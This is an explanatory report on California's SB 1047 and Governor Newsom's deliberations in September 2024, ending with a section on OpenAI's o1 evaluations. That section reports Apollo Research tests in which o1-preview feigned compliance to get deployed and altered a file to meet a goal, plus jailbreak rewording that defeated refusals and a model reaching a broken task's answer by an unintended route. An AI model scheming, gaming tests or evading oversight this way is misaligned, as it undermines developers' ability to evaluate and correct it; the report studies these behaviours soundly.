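# Newsom's decision on California's AI safety bill SB 1047, September 2024

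## What would SB 1047 have required, and why was the decision Newsom's?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have set safety duties for the companies building the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. California's Legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. In mid-September he had not said which he would do.

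The bill went through ten amended versions in seven months. Newsom decided on the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses had approved and sent to him.

### Which models, and which harms

The duties would have applied to the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million, as estimated by the developer from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Because both conditions had to hold, a fall in computing prices could have exempted a training run of a given size. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have set the number of operations by regulation. The dollar figure would have stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. No existing model had reached the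 threshold when the Assembly voted in late August, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

A company could also have come under the bill by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model, often one built by somebody else. This applied only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that adapted another company's covered model for less than that would have had no obligations under the bill.

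All of these duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The same level of harm counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight, and if the act would be a crime when done by a person intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. Other grave harms "of comparable severity" also counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties". It did not cover deepfakes, biased hiring software or most of the other AI harms then in the news.

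The model also had to have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it. The harm did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the dangerous information elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organizations, gave an example of harm that would still count. In his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a model that used obscure virology papers to piece together a usable bioweapon would fall under the law, because only a specialist could have done the same from public sources.

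### What developers would have had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training run, the model itself and any copies or modified versions under the developer's control. The limit to what the developer controlled mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers would not have had to shut down copies running on other people's machines.

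The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's central requirement. The protocol had to describe the company's safeguards, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown. It also had to address changes others might make to the model after training, such as removing its safeguards, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff would have had to take responsibility for compliance. The company would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and the attorney general could have requested the full version.

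Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for much beyond further training and evaluation. The developer would have made this judgment without needing a state agency's approval, but could have been held accountable for it later.

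After release the duties were mostly about reporting:

- Each year from 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.
- Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general.
- The developer would report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, the failure of important controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

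SB 1047 would also have barred developers from preventing employees from telling the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the law or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from punishing them if they did. These protections would have reached further than the rest of the bill, extending to models below the thresholds, to contractors and to unpaid advisers on critical harm. Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give each person who complained a monthly update.

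The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether they planned to train one, and keep records for seven years.

### Reasonable care and the attorney general

Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and how demanding the bill would have been depends on what that phrase means. The bill did not define it. The phrase comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and Calvin gives its ordinary meaning as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

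The bill listed four factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other companies tied the legal standard to industry practice. A company that lagged behind careful competitors would have struggled to defend itself, but if the whole industry was careless, the comparison would have set a low standard.

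The attorney general would have enforced the bill through civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million, much less than the $500 million of damage in the bill's definition of critical harm. But the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. A developer could not use its contracts to pass this liability on to customers.

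### What changed in August

Several of these provisions were only weeks old. On 15 August, as the bill cleared the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Wiener accepted a large set of amendments in response to companies, academics and open-source developers. The main changes listed below come from Calvin and from the successive official digests in *SB 1047*, the California news organization CalMatters' page tracking the bill.

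| | Before the amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board |
| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement to the attorney general |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only after harm, or with an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
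| Safety protocol | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Most of these changes loosened the bill, though the earlier audits and the duty to publish made it stricter. Some supporters thought it had lost too much. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, overstated the change when he complained that the state could now act only after something very bad had happened. The attorney general could still sue over an imminent risk and ask for an injunction before any harm, although Calvin concedes that California courts set a high bar for one. On the other side, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the effort in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still found "substantial problems" with the bill.

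Marcus's complaint appears in *AI #78*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly survey of AI news. Mowshowitz writes his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, full time, funded by anonymous donors and subscribers. *Pick Your Poison*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview, describes the newsletter as the nearest thing the field has to a running chronicle. Mowshowitz wanted SB 1047 to become law, and he still thought it "a highly useful bill" after the August changes. His 19 September issue, *AI #82*, followed the debate while Newsom was deciding, and it is best read as the work of an informed advocate for the bill.

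The reaction of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, was the most closely watched. In July it had offered to support the bill only if Wiener amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, its requests included abolishing the Frontier Model Division, dropping the checks on cloud customers, and removing penalties for violations that led to no harm or imminent risk. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the company now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024).

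The letter praised the bill for making companies adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, since at the time nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its own tests. It considered compliance feasible for a company like Anthropic. It was still concerned about the powers the state would have before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would then have to measure compliance with a standard as open-ended as reasonable care. It called the attorney general's right to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". The bill also still included the 72-hour deadline and the checks on cloud customers.

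Amodei described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the one Anthropic had wanted. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had gotten more than that. By his count, it had won three of its six major requests outright and most of two others, and had lost only on the cloud checks. The requests were not equally important, so neither estimate is a good measure of how much Anthropic gained. Anthropic, which would have had to obey the law, told Newsom in its letter that it could accept the bill's requirements. But this was only one company's view, and Anthropic had helped shape the amendments.

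### The votes and the governor's choice

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate first passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. Because the text had changed, the bill went back to the Senate, which agreed to the amendments on 29 August by 30 to 9. These figures come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a log of every action on the bill, and the dates match those on the enrolled text. Some other counts of the August votes differ by one vote; for example, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Wiener's office, gives the Assembly result as 49 to 15. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

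Article IV of the *California Constitution*, as published online by Justia, gave Newsom three options. He could sign the bill into law, veto it by returning it with his objections to the Senate, where it began, or do nothing, in which case it would become law without his signature after 30 September. He could not send it back for changes. A California governor can strike or reduce individual items of spending but must otherwise accept or reject a bill as a whole, and the Legislature's deadline for passing ordinary bills that year had been 31 August.

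The Legislature could override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed with enough votes in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly. Even a larger majority would probably have made no difference. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both houses by two-thirds or more, and the Legislature had not overridden a governor since Jerry Brown's first governorship. Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, dates the last override of a vetoed bill to July 1979 and of a single vetoed spending item to February 1980.

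Political scientists who spoke to CalMatters attributed the Legislature's reluctance to override vetoes to self-interest. Dan Schnur, who teaches at several California universities, said that a governor who has been overridden is likely to veto more bills, especially those by members who voted for the override. Thad Kousser of the University of California, San Diego, suggested that legislators are sometimes glad to let the governor kill a bill they would rather not vote against themselves. Wiener thought the Legislature should use the power occasionally but did not expect it to. After losing a different bill that autumn, he told CalMatters that in the Capitol "veto overrides just don't happen". Mowshowitz had already written in August, before either house took its final vote, that all the arguments over SB 1047 mattered only insofar as they influenced Newsom.

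## What did Newsom say he was weighing, and how strong were his reasons?

Newsom first spoke directly about SB 1047 on 17 September, eight days after he received the bill. He was at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, for an onstage conversation with the software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff. A notice from the Office of the Governor of California, *TODAY* (2024), listed the topics as AI, climate change and the state's business climate. Benioff is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

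### The Dreamforce remarks

Newsom told an audience that his administration had spent a couple of years looking for rules that would support "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He said SB 1047 made this difficult because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". A law has a chilling effect when people give up something lawful for fear of being sued or punished. Fortune (2024) reported Newsom's remark, crediting the technology site TechCrunch.

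He was also worried about California's position in the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, quoted in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He thought that signing the wrong bills over a few years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness. He was trying to work out which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said, "I can't solve for everything." He described some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature as "more surgical" than SB 1047.

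In the same conversation, Newsom also acknowledged the concerns of the bill's supporters. He spoke of "a deep sense of responsibility to address some of those more extreme concerns", which he said even the technology's biggest promoters shared.

At the conference, Newsom also told the Los Angeles Times that he had stood backstage while two leaders in the field argued about the bill in front of him, one saying he should "absolutely" sign it and the other "absolutely not". He said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and was the rare kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking, but both sides had reason to keep calling. In *AI #83*, published the following week, Mowshowitz told readers to call, and added that he hoped the remark was not code for "still fielding bribe offers".

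### The "more surgical" bills

Newsom signed five narrower AI bills on the day he spoke. Two dealt with digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance, and he signed those at the Los Angeles headquarters of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (Los Angeles Times, 2024). AB 2602 lets performers who had neither a lawyer nor a union when they agreed to a contract escape a clause that allows a replica of them without reasonably describing its uses. AB 1836 restricts the use of dead performers' replicas in films and recordings without prior consent.

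The other three dealt with elections, and *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) announced them together. During set periods around an election, AB 2655 requires online platforms with at least a million users in the state to remove or label deceptive election content that people report. AB 2839 extends a ban on knowingly distributing deceptive election material from 60 to 120 days. AB 2355 requires political committees to disclose when AI has generated or substantially altered an advertisement.

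The election bills responded to a risk that was, in Newsom's terms, demonstrable. Elon Musk had already shared a doctored video that imitated Vice President Kamala Harris's voice, and Newsom had promised to outlaw such imitations in advertisements. "These bills were urgent for me to get done," he told Lee (2024), in *Newsom signs bills to protect performers and fight deepfakes*, because early voting had begun. But a narrow bill could still run into legal trouble. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* reports that a federal judge soon blocked enforcement of one of the political deepfake laws.

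Newsom did not always side with technology companies when they objected to a bill. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive" social media feeds for children, over the opposition of two industry trade associations. Like the deepfake bills, SB 976 restricts a particular use of a product, whereas SB 1047 would have put duties on a developer before anyone knew how people would use the model.

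### How observers read him

Many people took the Dreamforce remarks as bad news for the bill. On the prediction market Polymarket, the chance of SB 1047 becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent that day, according to Mowshowitz's post on the veto. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, said afterwards that the comment about a chilling effect had made a veto obvious to everyone paying attention. In *Sad times for AI safety*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had wanted Newsom to sign, also recalled "clear prior indications" of a veto.

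Ball and Aaronson already knew the result when they wrote. When Newsom spoke, the market still gave the bill a one-in-five chance, and reporters treated the question as open. Meyer (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs anti-deepfake laws*, wrote the next morning that Newsom had not made up his mind, and Newsom told the Los Angeles Times the same.

Mowshowitz also passed on a more cynical theory in *AI #83*, that Newsom had signed the other bills to see whether the actors would then forget about SB 1047. Some of the actors reportedly felt that he had "played" them. But nobody outside the governor's office could check whether that was his motive, and the approaching election is enough to explain the timing of three of the five signatures.

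The remarks show that Newsom had taken the opponents' arguments seriously. His wording resembled that of *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto whose list of signatories was last updated the evening before he spoke. The petitioners told him that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. "Chilling effect" is a common legal phrase, so he may not have taken it from them. His other two concerns, competitiveness and hypothetical risk, were also standard arguments against the bill by then.

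### Would developers have stopped releasing open-weight models?

A company that sells access to a model through its own website can monitor how people use it, block some of them and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because others can then remove the safeguards and run the modified model in private. SB 1047 would still have required the original developer to take reasonable care over what such modified versions might do. A company's lawyers may well advise it not to publish the weights if it cannot control the risk and does not know how a court will judge its precautions.

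A numerical example shows how far this responsibility extended. Suppose a lab spends $150 million on 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model and then publishes the weights. The model exceeds both of the bill's thresholds. Three outsiders fine-tune it, each paying the lab's rate for computing power, $1 million per 10^24 operations.

| Cost of the fine-tuning | Operations | Who has duties under the bill for the new version |
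|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 2 × 10^23 | The original lab |
| $15 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | The original lab |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | The outsider |

In the $15 million case, the duties surprisingly stay with the lab, because the outsider has spent more than $10 million but used fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. At these prices, the lab would have remained responsible for versions that others had spent up to $30 million changing. Cheaper computing would have lowered that limit, but never below $10 million.

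If a terrorist had used the $200,000 version to make a biological weapon, the lab would have been liable only if the attorney general showed that it had failed to take reasonable care and that its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) was therefore wrong to tell Newsom, in a letter of 6 September, that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability".

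But it was hard to say what reasonable care would have meant here. A lab that knew outsiders could cheaply strip out its safeguards could not have relied on them. It would have had to test the model without them, and if that version gave real help with a weapon, reasonable care might have meant not publishing the weights at all. The $40 million case was uncertain because the bill had no formula for dividing the blame. The outsider would have become the developer of a covered model, with its own protocol to write and tests to run, but the attorney general could still have argued that the dangerous ability was there from the start and that the lab had been careless to release it.

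Opponents expected labs to respond to the bill by releasing fewer open models. While the bill was still in the Legislature, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a coalition letter on it. The signatories conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They warned that this would also hurt safety researchers, who depend on open models for much of their work. Smaller organizations shared the worry. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, submitted comments on the bill with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organizations central to open AI development, and later warned Newsom of "serious harms" to the open-source ecosystem.

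Some claims against the bill were plainly exaggerated. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post about an earlier version, describes people on Twitter saying that the bill would ban open-source AI or even all AI. The final bill's shutdown requirement did not cover downloaded copies of a model.

Mowshowitz dismissed the petition because it predicted a chilling effect on "exactly the businesses that SB 1047 does not impact". He was right that the bill would have imposed no duties on a start-up with an ordinary budget, but he did not address the petition's point about a "downstream" effect. Many start-ups build on models that much richer companies give away. If Meta, the largest of those companies, had stopped publishing its best models, the start-ups would have suffered even though the bill did not apply to them.

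Mowshowitz had a better answer to the complaint that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", which appeared in a joint letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024). Punishing misuse works when the state can find the person responsible and the threat of punishment deters them. It does little against a hostile government or a terrorist group, and nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of computers. Mowshowitz argued that only the developer can prevent harms of that kind. This would be a poor argument for holding developers responsible for every fraud or fake image, but SB 1047 covered only critical harm.

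The open-weight objection was the best of Newsom's three. It applied only to the few companies that could spend $100 million on a model and were willing to give it away, but many others depended on them. How much the bill would have hurt those others depends on how dangerous the next open models turned out to be. If a model was harmless even without its safeguards, a lab with good tests would have had a strong defense in court, and withholding the model would have been a real loss. But the bill was meant to keep the weights private if the model could help kill thousands of people.

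### Would California have lost its lead?

Any California governor would have had reason to worry about harming the state's AI industry. Newsom later wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Apple, told the Los Angeles Times that the industry was critical to the state budget and the social programs it funds. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had written to Wiener in the summer that the bill would discourage investment, weaken the United States' lead in AI and put "arbitrary obstacles" in the way of companies creating jobs in California.

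Newsom had held views like these long before SB 1047. As a young businessman, he was annoyed when San Francisco made him install a mop sink in a carpeted wine shop, an experience that helped draw him into government. His 2013 book, *Citizenville*, opens with his embarrassment at learning that Estonia had been using mobile phones to pay for parking for years before San Francisco did. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, viewed his attitude less favorably. She told the newspaper that Newsom's favorite word was "innovation" and that he seemed to think even smart regulation got in its way.

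A company could not have escaped SB 1047 by leaving California, which weakens the argument. The bill would have applied to developers doing business in the state, wherever they had their headquarters. The newsletter Strange Loop Canon took this to mean "almost everyone" with a large model. A lab that moved from San Francisco to Austin would have kept all its duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers, and a competitor already in Austin would have had the same duties. Musk's position also fits the argument poorly, since he had threatened to move his companies out of California because of its policies but supported this bill.

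This answers only part of the objection. A law that applies to every American developer might still help foreign ones that do no business in California, which was part of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint. Newsom had also spoken of the effect of several bad bills over several years. Founders choosing where to start a company might have seen SB 1047 as a sign of more to come, particularly because it left some details to be decided later. According to a discussion on the legal site Lawfare, the governor would have appointed five of the nine members of the new Board of Frontier Models. That might have reassured Newsom, but his own term was due to end in January 2027, just as the state's power to reset the computing threshold began.

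Mowshowitz used share prices to check whether investors thought the bill would hurt the AI industry. If they did, the shares of companies such as Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft should have risen on 17 September, when the bill's chances of becoming law dropped by 26 percentage points. He found no substantial movement that day or when markets opened after the veto.

This is some evidence against the direst predictions, but the test could not have detected a moderate cost. If the bill would have reduced a company's value by 2 percent, a 26-point drop in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by about half a percent, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily changes. Share prices also don't measure where a company does its work. If Google moved a thousand researchers to another state, California would lose tax revenue, but Google's shareholders might lose nothing.

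There was little reason to fear that existing companies would leave California. The possible loss of companies not yet founded was harder to refute, but Newsom gave no estimate of its size in his reported remarks.

### Were the harms too hypothetical?

No AI model had caused a critical harm, while Newsom had a long list of AI problems that people were already experiencing. Democrats on the House Science Committee had made the same comparison, calling the bill "skewed towards addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of demonstrable ones. From the New World, an opponent's newsletter, quotes the passage.

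Newsom said he could not solve for everything, which is a weak reason for a veto. The Legislature had already done the work on SB 1047, and signing it would not have stopped him from signing the deepfake bills too. He signed five other AI bills on the day he made the remark. Enforcing a law that covered a handful of very large developers would have taken only a small part of the state's limited enforcement money and staff.

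The House Science Committee Democrats, who had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus, also had a more serious objection. They considered AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They thought the standards, benchmarks and tests that companies would need to comply were badly underdeveloped, and experts disagreed even about what the field should cover. A lab might follow its protocol and still miss the danger, because nobody yet knew how to test for it. A judge deciding whether the lab had taken reasonable care would have had little settled science to rely on.

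Supporters answered that a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe has to come before the catastrophe. The actor Mark Ruffalo, in *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, compared the bill to a seat belt, which people wear even though they don't expect to crash. The comparison is only partly apt, because governments require seat belts based on records of many crashes, and no such records exist for disasters caused by AI. Without them, the argument from prevention could justify a precaution against almost anything a legislator can imagine. It is most persuasive when the precaution imposes little burden and the possible loss is enormous. Newsom accepted the basic point when he wrote, in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe.

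SB 1047 also required less scientific certainty than the committee's objection implies. It did not prescribe a particular test, and because the protocols would have been public, outsiders could have compared the companies' methods and criticized the poor ones. Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, added that Wiener had revised the bill extensively in response to critics, and that the Legislature could pass a better one once someone worked out what it should contain. That is fair, but legislatures do not always fix their laws, and companies would have had to comply with this one in the meantime.

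Newsom's distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks leaves out an important case, in which nobody has yet suffered a harm but researchers can demonstrate a model's ability to cause it. For example, they can measure how much a model helps with the steps of making a pathogen, or whether it deceives the people testing it. OpenAI published results from tests of this kind when it released o1, five days before Newsom spoke at Dreamforce.

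## Did OpenAI's o1 make the risks less hypothetical?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. It was an early version of o1, which was still unfinished. Paying ChatGPT users and some outside developers could use the preview immediately. OpenAI released a smaller, faster model, o1-mini, the same day.

### A model that reasons before it answers

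Earlier chatbots usually began writing their answer immediately. o1-preview first produces a long "chain of thought", in which it breaks a problem into steps, tries approaches and drops those that fail. People already knew that language models often did better when asked to work step by step. OpenAI went further and trained the model to do this well through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results so that it becomes more likely to repeat what led to them. The company did not publish the details and showed users only a summary of each chain of thought.

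According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics exam rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per question. The gains were roughly logarithmic, so each equal improvement took several times as much computing. Still, a developer could get better answers from a finished model by letting it run longer.

The company compared both versions of o1 with GPT-4o, its main model until then. The mathematics and science scores below are for a single attempt at each question.

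| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Full o1, then unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics exam for top high school students | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |

OpenAI's announcement opened with the full model's results, which were much better than those of the model people could use. OpenAI did not publish a system card for the full o1 until 5 December (OpenAI, 2024).

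The mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 on harder problems and compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". With plenty of hints, it could reach a correct and well-written solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas by itself and made some real mistakes. Tao thought earlier models were closer to an incompetent student, so this was progress, though less than the exam scores might suggest.

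### What the biological tests measured

On the day of the release, OpenAI (2024) also published a system card, a report on the tests it had run and the risks it had found. The company rated the risk from its models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. Its rules allowed it to release a model only if the rating was medium or below with safeguards in place. It rated both o1-preview and o1-mini medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously.

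The medium rating for weapons was up from low for GPT-4o. OpenAI sensibly did not lower it to account for the safeguards. o1-preview responded safely to 93 percent of a difficult set of harmful requests, against 71 percent for GPT-4o. But when outside testers used software to keep rewording requests that the model had refused, it kept refusing only 44 percent of the time.

For biology, "medium" meant that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI tested this mostly by asking models questions and having 44 biology experts compare their answers with good answers from other experts, who could use the internet. The judges found o1-preview more accurate in 72 percent of comparisons, while GPT-4o was about level with the humans at 52 percent. The o1-preview figure is for a version without its final safety training, because the released version refused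 some of the questions. Six biologists also worked with the model for a week. All six found it more useful than the internet alone, and two said it helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online.

That last detail is the closest OpenAI came to addressing SB 1047's question of whether people could have found the same help elsewhere. Two people out of six is very thin evidence, and they were already experts.

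Some of the other results were weaker. On multiple-choice questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, o1-preview scored 69 percent and GPT-4o scored 67 percent. o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o at troubleshooting laboratory protocols but no better at planning molecular cloning, a routine technique for copying DNA.

Nobody made anything in a laboratory for these tests. OpenAI found that its models gave better advice to people who already knew the field. It concluded that they did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the work takes hands-on skills that a model cannot replace. That was a reasonable guess, but the company had not tested it. Outside scientists who examined o1-preview reported that its biological protocols were plausible, thorough and "comprehensive enough for novices". Both statements can be true, because a beginner may follow a good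 protocol and still fail in the laboratory.

### Did the model scheme?

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, looked for "scheming", by which it meant a model gaming the people or systems overseeing it to reach a goal. In its main experiment, Apollo told the model to achieve a particular goal in the long term, adding that "nothing else matters". It did not tell the model to deceive anyone. While working on a task, the model opened a file and discovered that its developers wanted something else.

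Apollo then ran two versions of each scenario. In one, the model found evidence that its developers would deploy it only if it did what they wanted. In the other, it had already been deployed, with little oversight. Everything else stayed the same, so a change in behavior would suggest that the model was faking the behavior its testers wanted.

o1-preview sometimes did exactly that. In one scenario it had the goal of maximizing economic growth, while the managers of a fictional planning company would approve it only if it favored sustainability. It chose the sustainable plan and explained in its chain of thought that this would get it deployed, after which it could work toward its real goal. In another it was supposed to flag as many transactions as possible as fraudulent, and it altered a figure in a file so that one more would qualify.

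Apollo concluded that o1-preview had the "basic capabilities" for simple in-context scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal during a task that conflicts with what developers or users want. It said such scheming tends to be visible in what the model writes. Its staff did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe this way, but they called this a subjective judgment and said their tests could not rule it out. They recommended monitoring such models' chains of thought in high-stakes work.

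Mowshowitz treated the findings as an emergency. He argued that deception of this kind appears by default once a model has a goal and can reason, and that developers should assume models like o1 are schemers until someone proves otherwise.

Several AI researchers and other readers told Mowshowitz he had misread the experiment. They said the model had deceived characters in a role-play, not its real developers, because the people instructing it had given it a goal and told it to pursue that goal at all costs. The fictional developers could not rewrite its instructions or read its chain of thought, while OpenAI could do both. One researcher who studies whether scheming can arise without such prompting worried that claims like his were false alarms that would make people dismiss later warnings. According to the forum post *OpenAI o1*, Apollo had tested whether the model could scheme, not whether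 it was inclined to.

Mowshowitz replied that people will give AI systems goals, sometimes in this sort of language, and that the model will then deceive whoever stands in the way. The warning is fair, but it describes a model that follows a reckless instruction too well. Apollo had not found a model that secretly works against the person instructing it, which is a different problem.

OpenAI's monitoring also supported the critics' view. The company used GPT-4o to check o1-preview's chains of thought and answers for about 100,000 artificial requests, and GPT-4o flagged 0.8 percent as deceptive. In about half of those, the chain of thought seemed to identify the answer as wrong. Usually the model had made up a reference because the user had asked for one. OpenAI found no case of the model deceiving a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. The monitor was only 92 percent accurate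 on a small set of known examples, so it may have missed some deceptive responses.

The evidence about what the model could do gave more support to Mowshowitz. GPT-4o had shown only weak ability in the same scenarios. In a cybersecurity exercise without such role-play, a version of o1-preview that lacked its final safety training was given a broken task and reached the answer in a way its testers had not intended. OpenAI considered this benign but acknowledged that it showed elements of power seeking.

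This mattered for SB 1047, which relied on developers to test their models before release. A model that can tell when it is being tested, and behave differently as a result, might pass a test it should fail. By September 2024 this ability was no longer hypothetical, although it took a strong prompt to elicit and the model's own writing revealed it.

METR, a research nonprofit, tested how well the models could carry out long tasks on their own. They did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tried, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". It had received o1-preview on 3 September and had to finish by 9 September. In that time, small changes to the software connecting the model to its tools improved the results a lot, and most of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR had good reason to think its scores were too low.

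### Abilities that a training threshold misses

Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, discussed the new models in Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien* the week after the release. He wrote that he would be surprised if either had crossed SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. This was a guess, because OpenAI had not published how many operations it had used to train them. If he was right, the bill would not have covered the first OpenAI model to be rated medium risk for weapons.

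Reinforcement learning would presumably have counted toward that total because it is part of training, but the computing a finished model uses to answer questions would not.

The philosopher Toby Ord later offered a rule of thumb for how much this matters, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Each tenfold increase in the computing spent on an answer is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

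effective training (in powers of ten) = actual training + 0.7 × extra computing per answer

A model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, would need 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, powers of ten more computing per answer to perform like a model trained with 10^26. That is roughly 27 times the usual amount. The rule is rough, and longer reasoning helps much more with mathematics and programming, where a model can check its work, than with most other tasks. Ord also noted that many techniques stopped helping after a certain point, though companies were quickly pushing that point back.

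The problem would have been hard to fix. From 2027 the state could have lowered the threshold for the number of operations, but the $100 million condition would have remained, so a model that cost less to train would still have been exempt. Counting the computing used for answers would have meant regulating how people use a model as well as the model itself. Ball thought this would require the government, or companies on its behalf, to monitor everyone's use of AI. He preferred laws about what people do with AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) likewise treats the shift toward reasoning as a threat to the rules governments had based on the scale of training.

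The bill would still have been of some use if Ball was right. He expected companies to keep training larger models and then apply o1's method to them, and many of those models would have crossed the threshold. The bill would have covered the most powerful models but missed some smaller ones that were also dangerous.

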